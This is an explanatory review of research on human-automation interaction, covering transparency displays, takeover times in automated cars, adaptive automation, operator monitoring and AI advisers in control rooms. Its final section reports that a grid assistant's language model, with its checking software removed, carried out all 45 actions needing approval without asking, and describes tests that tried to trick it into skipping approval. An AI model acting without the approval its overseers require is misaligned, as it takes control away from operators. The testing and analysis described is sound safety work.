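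Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers should not assume transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent. This matters more now than in 2009, because the automation that companies most want to add is increasingly of that kind.

### The situation-awareness-based transparency model

The best-known scheme for explaining such agents is the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency model*, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014 for military command and control. It has three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. A controller that is draining a vessel could display:

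1. its goal and current action: "draining to tank B, target level 2 metres";
2. its reasoning: "tank A is under repair";
3. its forecast and how uncertain it is: "target reached in 5 minutes, or later if the inflow rises".

Each level adds to the ones before it, so a designer can test how much information is enough. The model predicts that operators who see more levels will perform better and be more aware of the situation.

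Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on the model up to 2020 and found mixed evidence. Task performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but at other times it did not follow the model's levels at all. Effects on trust were sometimes convincing but sometimes limited to part of the data. The few effects on situation awareness were weak. Workload mostly did not change, which is mildly encouraging because the extra information might have increased it.

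"Level 2" can mean different things in different experiments because designers placed the same kind of information at different levels, even within one laboratory. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a comparison condition with no transparency display, since comparing only levels 1, 2 and 3 can't show what level 1 adds.

Later results have been more encouraging for simple advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the program showed only how it ranked the importance of speed, fuel and being hard to detect. In the other half, it also showed its calculations and the projected effects of conditions such as rain. With the extra information, the students decided more accurately and quickly, and reported a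 lower workload. Adding a statement that the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve results overall.

Better average accuracy can hide a serious problem, because people may simply agree with the program more often. The introduction to the same paper describes two earlier experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to accept advice, and another in which it made them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program gives 75 correct and 25 incorrect recommendations:

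| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Correct decisions in total | 75 | 79 |

Accuracy has risen by four points, but the person now accepts 15 bad recommendations instead of 10. This might be a good trade on a display for choosing delivery routes. In a refinery, one accepted mistake can do more harm than all the improved decisions prevent. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately.

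### Two meta-analyses with different answers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) and two reviews as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or increasing their workload. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average across comparable studies.

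The two results can both be right. Rajabiyazdi's conclusion covers the wider group of studies like the ten she included, and a benefit is harder to establish for that group when results vary a lot. She did not show that the average effect is zero.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose ten equally precise studies find an average improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would make each study's result vary by 0.25. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the uncertainty in the average is:

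0.25 / √10 ≈ 0.08, giving a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.45

This would be good evidence of a benefit. Now suppose the true effect also varies from one setting to another, with a standard deviation of 0.5:

√(0.25² + 0.5²) / √10 ≈ 0.18, giving an interval of about −0.05 to 0.65

The average is still 0.3, but the interval now includes zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve, transparency would make performance worse in about a quarter of settings.

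The choice of outcome measure probably matters too. Correctly accepting or rejecting a recommendation is close to what a transparency display is for, but "task performance" can also include how well a crew runs a plant, which depends on many other things. The benefit looks dependable in experiments where students choose between two vehicles, while the Halden results suggest that it depends on the kind of automation. This variation matters more to a control-room designer than the average does, because the display is for one particular control room.

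### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Transparency would be especially valuable if a higher *degree of automation* left operators less able to cope when the automation failed. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does. It may only collect information, or it may also analyse the information, choose an action and carry it out.

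In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Several of them also worked on the meta-analysis. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the system's versions from least to most automated and measured how closely the results followed that ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if a result always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relationship.

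| Result | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation helped when it worked and hurt when it failed. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. But Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that few of the experiments used professional operators in realistic settings.

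Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised procedure system, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

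Wickens and colleagues object mainly to the choice of failure in the simulator, where a relief valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working. A good procedure system should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the absence of harm is weak evidence about what happens when the procedure system itself becomes unavailable or recommends a wrong step.

They also question the measure of awareness. After each scenario, the operators judged which plant measurements had been important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, the study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, so it could have missed a real trade-off.

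The operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides show that the crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties, and poorer cooperation with the automation, when more of the procedure was automated. The ratings deserve more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them because, although people can misjudge their own performance, these were experienced operators describing the problem at issue.

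The study is still relevant despite the strong objection about what failed, because automation in real plants often goes wrong when the equipment it depends on does. MCAS acted as programmed on a false sensor reading. A complete test would include broken equipment, bad data reaching the automation, and a fault in the automation itself, since an operator might cope well with one and badly with another.

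Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that nobody can reliably say how automated a realistic task is. They tried to rank six scenarios from a 1998 Halden experiment by how often, and for how long, automatic devices were active. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question why design guidance relies on levels of automation at all. This is a fair warning against applying a single scale to a whole plant. It is less of a problem for experiments that compare versions of one system, because a version that suggests a step is clearly less automated than one that also carries it out.

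Laboratory evidence for the lumberjack effect is reasonably good, but evidence from control rooms is too thin to confirm or reject it. Designers should therefore plan for the possibility that operators will struggle when highly automated systems fail. According to slides published by NASA, transparency can reduce those difficulties. That may be true of simpler systems, but transparency had no reliable benefit in the nuclear experiment where automation ran the plant.

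### Newer designs

Some designers want to show the machine's state on the control itself, so that the operator doesn't have to look for it elsewhere. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) propose switches and buttons that move when the automation acts. If software turns off a pump, the pump's switch flips to "off". A button could also resist being pressed when that would be unsafe. In one example, the button that connects a generator to the grid gets easier to press as the two synchronize. The cover over an emergency stop could also open when conditions become unstable.

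Motorised sliders on audio mixing desks already work in a similar way, but Goedicke and colleagues have only early prototypes and say the hardware needs refining before anyone can establish whether the idea works. Operators may also miss a moving control, as the crew did in the 747 incident of 1985 when they did not notice their control wheel turning. A moving control may be most useful when the operator is about to touch it, and least useful during long periods of monitoring. It could also create new risks, for example if a motor jams and leaves the switch showing the wrong state.

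In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) proposes an "interpreter" display that could be added to the cockpits of existing aircraft. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing now and what it will do next, so pilots would not have to work this out from a label. Mumaw attributes the lack of better displays to economics, because manufacturers want to avoid new training and certification costs and want pilots to be able to move between models without a new qualification.

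The design has had some initial evaluation. A demanding test would be to repeat the flight to Los Angeles in which the autopilot switched to VNAV ALT and nine pilots looked at that label but did nothing. This time, the interpreter display would plainly show the aircraft continuing at cruising altitude past the planned start of its descent, and researchers could count how many pilots corrected the mode in time.

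## Experiments on handing over control and on sensing the operator's state

A *handover* is a transfer of control between a machine and a person, or between two people or control stations. A better display helps an operator who is already watching, but a handover often brings in someone who has been doing something else. Both parties must know who has control, and the receiver must also know the system's state. The party giving up control needs some evidence that the receiver knows that state.

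### What people do, and what a machine can do

Flight instructors and students hand over control with three spoken calls, which *Positive transfer of controls* (2008) reproduces from official US guidance. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats the first call. A visual check then confirms that the student has them. If the student doesn't answer, the instructor can keep flying.

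The calls establish who is flying, but not what the aircraft is set to do. Air traffic controllers check some of this through read-back. A controller clears an aircraft to 5,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude, and the controller listens for a mistake. Read-back catches misheard numbers, but a pilot can repeat "5,000" correctly while the autopilot is about to climb through that altitude, as the MD-88's autopilot did.

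Operators at a process plant have much more to pass on. HSE's *Shift handover* advises them to hand over face to face, in speech and in writing, with the outgoing and incoming operators both taking responsibility. The information should be based on an analysis of what the incoming operator needs. At Sellafield in 1983, a failure of communication between shifts led to a discharge of highly radioactive liquid into the sea. According to the website Human Factors 101, the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster found no written procedure for shift handover, and the lead production operator decided what to mention. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* describes a study of 16 offshore companies, some of which did little or no checking of their handovers. The Keil Centre, which wrote guidance on the subject for HSE, recommends longer handovers after longer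 absences.

A machine can take part in some of these steps:

| What the handover must establish | Between two shifts | From a car to its driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | The outgoing operator stays until the incoming one accepts the desk | The car keeps driving until the driver steers or brakes, then shows that automation is off |
| What state the system is in | Conversation and log, plus an automatic list of shelved alarms, changed settings and devices in manual | The car shows why it is handing over and where the hazard is |
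| That the receiver knows | The incoming operator restates the main points and asks questions | Sensors detect hands and gaze, but not understanding |

An automatic list will include every shelved alarm, even when the operator is tired after a night shift, but it will leave out anything nobody entered, such as an operator's suspicion about a pump or the changed meaning of the level gauge at Toledo.

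Software can also enforce the order of the steps, which the backup steering mode on the *John S. McCain* did not do. But a machine often hands over because it has reached its limits, so it can't always keep control until the person is ready. It needs a safe fallback, such as slowing down, in case nobody responds.

### How long drivers take to respond

Most research on this problem concerns cars with *conditional automation* (SAE Level 3). The driver may do other things while the car drives, but must take over when it issues a *takeover request*. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. They defined takeover time as the interval between the request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's intervention. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions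 ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

To find out what lengthens takeover, they compared conditions within the same study:

| Change | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 seconds |
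| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 seconds |

(*Based on five or fewer studies.)

Age had no consistent effect. The first row shows that drivers take longer when they have the time, for example to check the mirrors. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an emergency more than a good handover. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Because practice affects takeover time, the averages may not represent real driving. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a real driver may go months without a takeover request. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded.

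Designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists one condition in which young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.6 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 20 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 1,000 would need nearly 14. The situation was not urgent, so some of the slow drivers could probably have responded faster. According to EE World, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in non-critical conditions.

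Seven seconds is a common *time budget*, the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed budget suits every driver and situation. They propose calculating it each time:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the experiments they compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended budgets left a further 6. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, a car would need to recognise its limits about 290 metres ahead:

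(2.65 + 6) × 33.3 ≈ 288 metres

With a much longer budget, drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. The prediction is also hard to make. Liang and colleagues class steering and pedal sensors as widely validated for this purpose, but gaze-tracking cameras and wearable heart monitors as still emerging.

### Regaining the wheel before regaining understanding

In a 2013 simulator experiment, drivers looked up from what they were doing about 0.5 seconds after a takeover request, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) measured how long it takes to understand the surrounding traffic. In the study, 34 people watched animated clips of 1 to 20 seconds, showing the view from a car on a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars around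 it. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

The viewers placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, after which their accuracy levelled off. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Speed differences take longer to judge than positions because they are visible only as changes over time. In the clips, the other cars' speeds differed from that of the viewer's car by at most 2.5 metres a second. If a car 50 metres ahead is 1.25 metres a second slower, the gap shrinks by only 2.5% in one second, but by 25% in ten.

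Real drivers may do better than this in dangerous situations, because a stopped car or one approaching very fast is easier to notice. They may also do worse, because they have to steer at the same time and may have just put down a phone. The viewers were all aged 20 to 31, sat at a monitor and knew what they would have to report. Lu and colleagues also cite a simulator study by Samuel and others, in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout.

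A car could therefore record a successful takeover several seconds before the driver knows where the surrounding traffic is. Designers could keep some automatic steering and braking active during those seconds, but the car would then have to show clearly whether it or the driver was controlling each function.

### Adaptive automation

A machine could also decide when to hand over by monitoring the operator. *Adaptive automation* does this in a loop:

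1. *Measure*: sensors record signals such as eye movements, pupil size and heart rate, and the computer logs the operator's actions.
2. *Estimate*: software converts these signals into an estimate of workload, fatigue or attention.
3. *Adapt*: if the estimated workload is too high, automation takes over a task. If it is too low, the operator gets a task back.

Step 2 is the hardest. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light, and climbing stairs also raises the heart rate. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* suggests monitoring awareness by counting how many times a second the driver's eyes settle on something, but that count doesn't show what the driver has understood. In step 3, taking a task away lowers the operator's workload, which may trigger the task's return and raise the workload again. The limits for taking and returning tasks therefore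 need a gap between them, like the deadband on an alarm.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.35. Systems triggered by the operator's state did best, and those triggered by a drop in performance did worst. Some operators apparently disliked losing a task just after making a mistake. Almost nothing is known about the effect on manual skills, because only two of the studies tested people on manual work afterwards, with mixed results.

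### The Army aviator experiment

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examines how an adaptive system should hand tasks over. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 qualified Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They responded to warning lights, tuned radios when they heard their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and balanced fuel between tanks. Automation could do any of these tasks, with a target score of 80% (85% for the joystick task).

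The system decided when to help using a model that calculated the operator's workload from the tasks in progress. The researchers used it instead of sensors because they considered sensor-based decisions technically infeasible for now. The model could look 5 seconds ahead because the computer held the script of coming events. Eye and heart sensors only recorded the results.

Each aviator did four 10-minute sessions, which combined two displays with two kinds of handoff:

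- The *transparent* display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload, the limits at which the system would act, and some controls for changing how it decided. The *opaque* display had only the switches for automating each task.
- In a *voluntary* handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In a *forced* handoff, the system made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.

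The researchers paused the sessions to ask participants what was happening, a standard way of testing situation awareness. They combined the answers with ratings, scores and sensor data into overall measures of workload, awareness and trust. The effect size η² ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 an effect accounts for as much variation as remains unexplained.

| Overall measure | Type of display | Type of handoff | Combination of the two |
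|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.35, higher with transparent | 0.07, not significant | 0.29 |
| Situation awareness | 0.29, better with opaque | 0.58, better with voluntary | 0.24 |
| Trust | 0.11, not significant | 0.34, higher with voluntary | 0.10, not significant |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparent displays raised workload and that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension. They judged the opaque display with voluntary handoffs best overall and recommend it as the default for Army aircraft, with explanations available on request.

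The averages they published for individual measures support only part of this:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (%) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
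| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs. Multitasking efficiency and warning-light scores were better with the transparent display, although Vogl and colleagues cite both as evidence of higher workload with it. Projection was also much better with that display, and the aviators' own workload ratings barely differed. Swapped column labels can't explain the conflict, because correcting them would also reverse the comprehension result for the displays. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence against transparency, especially since Johnson's review found that transparent adaptive systems tended to do better.

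The finding about voluntary handoffs is stronger, though the test may have favoured them. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people are more likely to remember a change if they pressed the switch themselves. The forced condition was also unusually strict, because the aviators could not take a task back. A system that acted first but let them reverse the change might have done nearly as well as voluntary handoffs. The "opaque" display still had the task switches, so the result does not support hiding who has control.

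Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that a desktop task battery lacks the complexity, stress and stakes of a mission. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether aviators would start accepting every suggestion without thinking.

### Why most attention alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alerts if inattention is rare. Suppose an operator is inattentive in 2% of minutes, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also sounds in 5% of the attentive ones. In 1,000 minutes:

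inattentive minutes detected = 20 × 0.90 = 18

attentive minutes with a false alert = 980 × 0.05 = 49

share of alerts that are correct = 18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

Over an eight-hour shift, the operator would get about 32 alerts, of which 23 or 24 would be false. Ficarella's eye-movement classifier, which was right at most 56% of the time, would do far worse. If its miss and false-alarm rates were equal, only about 2.5% of its alerts would be correct, hardly better than alerting at random.

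Catching more of the inattentive minutes barely helps, because most of the false alerts come from the far more numerous attentive ones:

| Detector | Correct alerts per 1,000 minutes | False alerts per 1,000 minutes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, sounds in 5% of attentive minutes | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Catches 100%, sounds in 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Catches 90%, sounds in 1% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
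| First detector, but needs two detections in a row | 16 | 2.5 | 87% |

The last row assumes that lapses continue into the next minute and that errors in successive minutes are independent. The second assumption is doubtful, because glasses that cause a camera error at 10:00 will still cause one at 10:01. Waiting another minute may be acceptable in a control room but is useless in a car.

Designers can also limit alerts to periods when lapses are common. If the operator were inattentive in 20% of minutes during a long quiet stretch, 82% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

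The response to an alert should depend on how reliable the alert is. A detector that is right 27% of the time could reasonably trigger a soft chime or highlight an unacknowledged change on the display, which would barely disturb an attentive operator. A forced handoff would take work away from an attentive operator in nearly three cases out of four. Stronger action should require more evidence, such as no response to the chime while a reading approaches its limit.

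### Objections to sensing operators

Cameras and heart monitors that track an operator's attention can also reveal illness, a hangover or a bad night's sleep, and an employer could use the recordings to discipline staff. Operators who fear this have a reason to hide their fatigue, and hiding it makes the system less safe.

The usual way to protect operators is to process the signals on the device, keep only the current estimate of their state and delete the rest. This protects them well, but it also deletes records that would show how often the alerts are false and that could help explain an accident. Investigators of the San Antonio crash, for example, relied on stored gaze data. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short recording that is continually overwritten, save it only after an accident and forbid its use for discipline. Volunteers could supply the data on false alerts in a separate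 trial.

People can also fool a monitor. A weight on a steering wheel can imitate a hand, and a driver who learns that a glance at the road silences the chime may glance without taking anything in. Combining several signals makes cheating harder, but any signal that is easy to produce without paying attention will eventually become a habit. A better check requires a response that depends on the task, such as entering a reading that has just changed.

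The most serious objection is that these signals don't show what the operator believes. BlueCruise classified a driver who was probably looking at a phone as attentive, and even a perfect gaze tracker could not have shown which pilots misunderstood the label "VNAV ALT". Similarly, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that a widely used sleepiness scale does not directly measure visual attention or situation awareness.

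A machine can sometimes infer an operator's false belief from their commands, without sensing the body, as with the disconnected wheel on the *John S. McCain*. Such a check is inexpensive, raises few privacy concerns and produces few false alarms. But it works only after the operator has acted, so it can't detect someone who wrongly believes that no action is needed.

### Asking the operator

A direct question can reveal that kind of error. Asking the MD-88 captain "At what altitude will the aircraft level off?" would have exposed the mistake before the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. The question must have an answer that the machine can check, unlike "Are you aware of the situation?", to which almost anyone will say "yes".

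A refinery can't be paused while people answer questions, as a simulator can. Being asked a question may also lead people to suspect that something is wrong, which spoils the question as a measurement but could make it a useful alert.

Sensors and questions work better together than either does alone. The detector in the example would sound about four times an hour. If each alert triggered a question that took five seconds to answer, the operator would spend about 20 seconds an hour answering, and a false alert would do little more than briefly annoy them. A wrong answer would also show what the operator had misunderstood, which the detector can't do. The detector would still miss an operator who looks alert but is mistaken, so some questions should come at fixed points, such as the start of a shift or before the automation hands back a task.

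A driver who must urgently take over control of a car within 8 seconds needs all of that time to look at the road and has none left for questions.

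## Studies of AI advisers in control rooms

Control-room operators often have minutes to act, rather than the seconds a driver has, so they have time to take advice. An *AI adviser* is a program trained on data to diagnose faults or choose remedies. It recommends actions, which the operator can accept or reject.

Like a learned valve controller, an AI adviser may have no defined modes that a display could show, and nobody can predict exactly when its recommendation will change from "reduce the feed" to "shut down". It may also be excellent at faults that resemble its training data and poor at others. Its recommendations look the same in both cases, so operators struggle to match their trust to its competence.

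A language model's explanations can mislead operators. If it recommends closing a valve, the reason it gives may not describe how it reached that recommendation. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that give testable evidence. "This vessel will overflow in six minutes" is testable because the operator can check it against the level and the flows, and it is useful even if the model reached its recommendation some other way.

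### Manual, joint and autonomous decisions

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, set out a framework for AI in power grids, railways and air traffic. They developed it with organisations that run such networks, including the French grid operator RTE and the Swiss and German railways. It distinguishes manual decisions, autonomous ones, and *co-learning*, in which operator and AI decide together and learn from each other. The framework says less about what the AI must know of the operator, but its examples imply the last column here:

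| Form | What the AI does | What the operator does | What the AI must know of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies information and suggestions | Explores the options and decides | Which problem the operator is working on, and how much time there is to read |
| Co-learning | Proposes solutions, checks the operator's, and learns from the response | Proposes solutions, checks the AI's, and adds facts it lacks | Why the operator accepted or rejected a proposal |
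| Autonomous | Decides and acts | Sets priorities and reviews the results | The operator's priorities, and whether the operator has followed events well enough to step in |

Co-learning is the most demanding. Suppose a power line is overloaded and the AI recommends changing the connections at a substation, but the operator cuts a generator's output instead. The operator may think the switching is unsafe, know that a crew is working at the substation, or be used to adjusting generators. An AI that records only the rejection can't distinguish between these reasons, and may learn to stop recommending a good remedy.

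Between joint and autonomous decisions lies *management by consent*, in which the AI acts once the operator approves. The time available for approval follows from what the framework calls the last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect automatically in 20 minutes and the remedy needs 12 minutes to take effect. The operator then has 8 minutes to decide. If checking a recommendation properly takes 3 minutes, the operator has time to check only two.

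An adviser could also imitate how the operator works. In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split a busy sector of airspace into smaller ones. Mussi and colleagues describe an AI that proposes these changes and learns from its logged interactions with supervisors. If it learned to match a supervisor's style, its advice would probably be easier to follow and more welcome. But a supervisor who tends to split sectors too late would then be advised to split them late, and might take this as confirmation that the timing is right. Experiments on style-matched advice therefore need to include cases in which the controller's usual solution is wrong, because acceptance rates alone will make matching look good. Mussi and colleagues also suggest "mirroring", in which the AI shows operators patterns in their own decisions to help them notice their biases.

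The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment. One proposal is to make the operator a "director" who assigns tasks to AI agents instead of watching them. This is a sensible answer to Bainbridge's worry about passive monitoring, although someone directing several fast agents could still spend most of the day approving their work. Another proposal is to estimate operators' stress from body signals and simplify the information they see accordingly. The paper acknowledges that regulations increasingly require human oversight, while how well people can provide it remains an open question.

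### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI adviser with 47 people in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Everyone had process diagrams, an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a suggestion box, which showed the cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm, and the steps and exact settings to use. The box blinked when the suggestion changed, and participants clicked to acknowledge it.

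Each participant faced three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A fault in the heat recovery section set off an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair it, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the session ended.

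The adviser has two parts. The first is an *influence diagram*, a probability model that its designers built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations. It estimates how likely each possible cause is, given the readings, and recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ (utility of the action if that cause is the true one × probability of the cause)

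Suppose the tank's pressure reading is falling. The model gives a 70% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed and 30% that the pressure sensor is faulty. With invented utilities from 0 to 100:

switch to the backup supply: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

check the sensor first: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51

The adviser recommends the backup, and would do so at any chance of a failed supply above about 46%. The recommendation looks the same at 47% as at 99%, so an operator who sees only the recommendation can't tell how close the decision was.

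The second part is a neural network that learned by trial and error in simulation. It computes an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve. The box shows this setting only if it lies within the range the influence diagram gives as reasonable. Otherwise it shows the range and the procedure. This is a good use of a learned component, because the network can refine the advice but can't move it outside limits that engineers can inspect.

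Abbas and colleagues report that the adviser lowered perceived workload and improved situation awareness. Participants whose settings differed more from the AI's also tended to have worse outcomes. However, the researchers treated the AI's settings as optimal. Accepting advice blindly is the best strategy when the advice is always good, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught a bad recommendation. The researchers also averaged each person's results over the three faults, so their results don't show whether the adviser helped most in the alarm flood, when operators would need it most.

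Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator and three faults in a larger study, *Managing the unexpected*. They divided 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had a rationalised alarm system, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had the AI adviser. The 47 participants in the earlier paper may be among these 92, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

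The rationalised alarms made little difference in the two quieter faults. In the alarm flood, fewer participants with rationalised alarms let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). This group also had a longer "response time", which in that scenario means they kept the temperature under control for longer, though Amazu and colleagues seem to count it against them. On-screen procedures had less effect. Participants who had them responded faster to the first fault and acknowledged fewer alarms during the flood, but there were few other clear differences.

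The researchers compared the first two groups on 31 measures and found significant differences on seven. One or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level, so the alarm system probably helped. When they added on-screen procedures, only three differences were significant, which is much weaker evidence of a benefit. Since ordinary alarm engineering seems to help on its own, a fair test of an adviser has to compare it with a control room whose alarms already work well. The four-group design allows for this by adding one aid at a time.

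Amazu and colleagues also wanted to predict whether an operator would respond correctly from the control system's own logs, without eye trackers or other intrusive sensors. The logs record how quickly someone takes manual control, which screens they open, and how many alarms they silence or acknowledge. The alarm counts are hard to interpret. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can mean an operator has failed to pick out the critical one, but in the alarm flood, the group with rationalised alarms acknowledged more alarms than the group without, and did better. They also cite an earlier study at Halden in which software classified workload from speech and system logs. It was right 61% of the time for crews and about 72% of the time when trained on a single operator.

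Most of the participants in the formaldehyde plant study were students. Professional operators might gain less from an adviser because they need it less, and they might be better at noticing bad advice. They could also follow the adviser more readily after months in which it had always been right.

### Language models behind an approval gate

Newer prototypes let operators ask a language model questions in ordinary words. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built one for the Greek transmission grid. The model chooses from nine permitted tools and fills in their settings, and separate software checks each request before running it. The model never acts on the grid directly or does any calculations itself.

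Six of the tools run without approval. They retrieve measurements, notifications and the grid's layout, or simulate the grid at a given hour. The model can propose using the other three, which simulate the loss of a line or start a forecast, but they need approval to run. None of the nine can open a breaker or change a generator's output, so the approvals in this prototype protect against unwanted computing work more than against physical harm.

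An approval works as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool and its settings, such as which lines to disconnect in the simulation.
2. The software suspends the request and issues a single-use token, valid for five minutes by default. The token works only for that user, session, tool and settings.
3. The operator approves by clicking a prompt. Typing "yes, go ahead" in the conversation has no effect.
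4. The software cancels the token, runs the tool, and logs the approval and the completed action as separate events. It also logs rejected and expired tokens.

The software also controls the numbers in the model's answers. The model refers to each result by a label such as "F1", and the software inserts the value with its unit, time and source. If the model writes a number itself, the software shows a summary of the results instead of the answer.

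Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on 118 tasks, including attempts to trick it into skipping approval. They ran them repeatedly with four language models, for 1,416 runs in total. No run used a forbidden tool, exceeded its limit on steps, skipped an approval or delivered a number without a source. With the checking software removed, one of the same models carried out all 45 actions that required approval without asking. This is strong evidence that the protection comes from the software around the model. It is not proof that the protection never fails, because even 1,416 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 470:

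0.05^(1/1416) ≈ 0.9979, so up to about 0.21% of runs could fail

In a separate set of 590 runs, the model completed 93.7% of tasks. On routine questions and simulations, it chose the right tool and settings 299 times out of 310. The 11 mistakes were plausible ones, such as retrieving solar output when asked for wind, or simulating the hour before or after the one requested. The numbers in those answers were genuine, but not the ones requested. At that rate, an operator who asked 40 questions in a shift would get one or two such answers. All four models are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is also harder for operators to stay alert for rarer errors.

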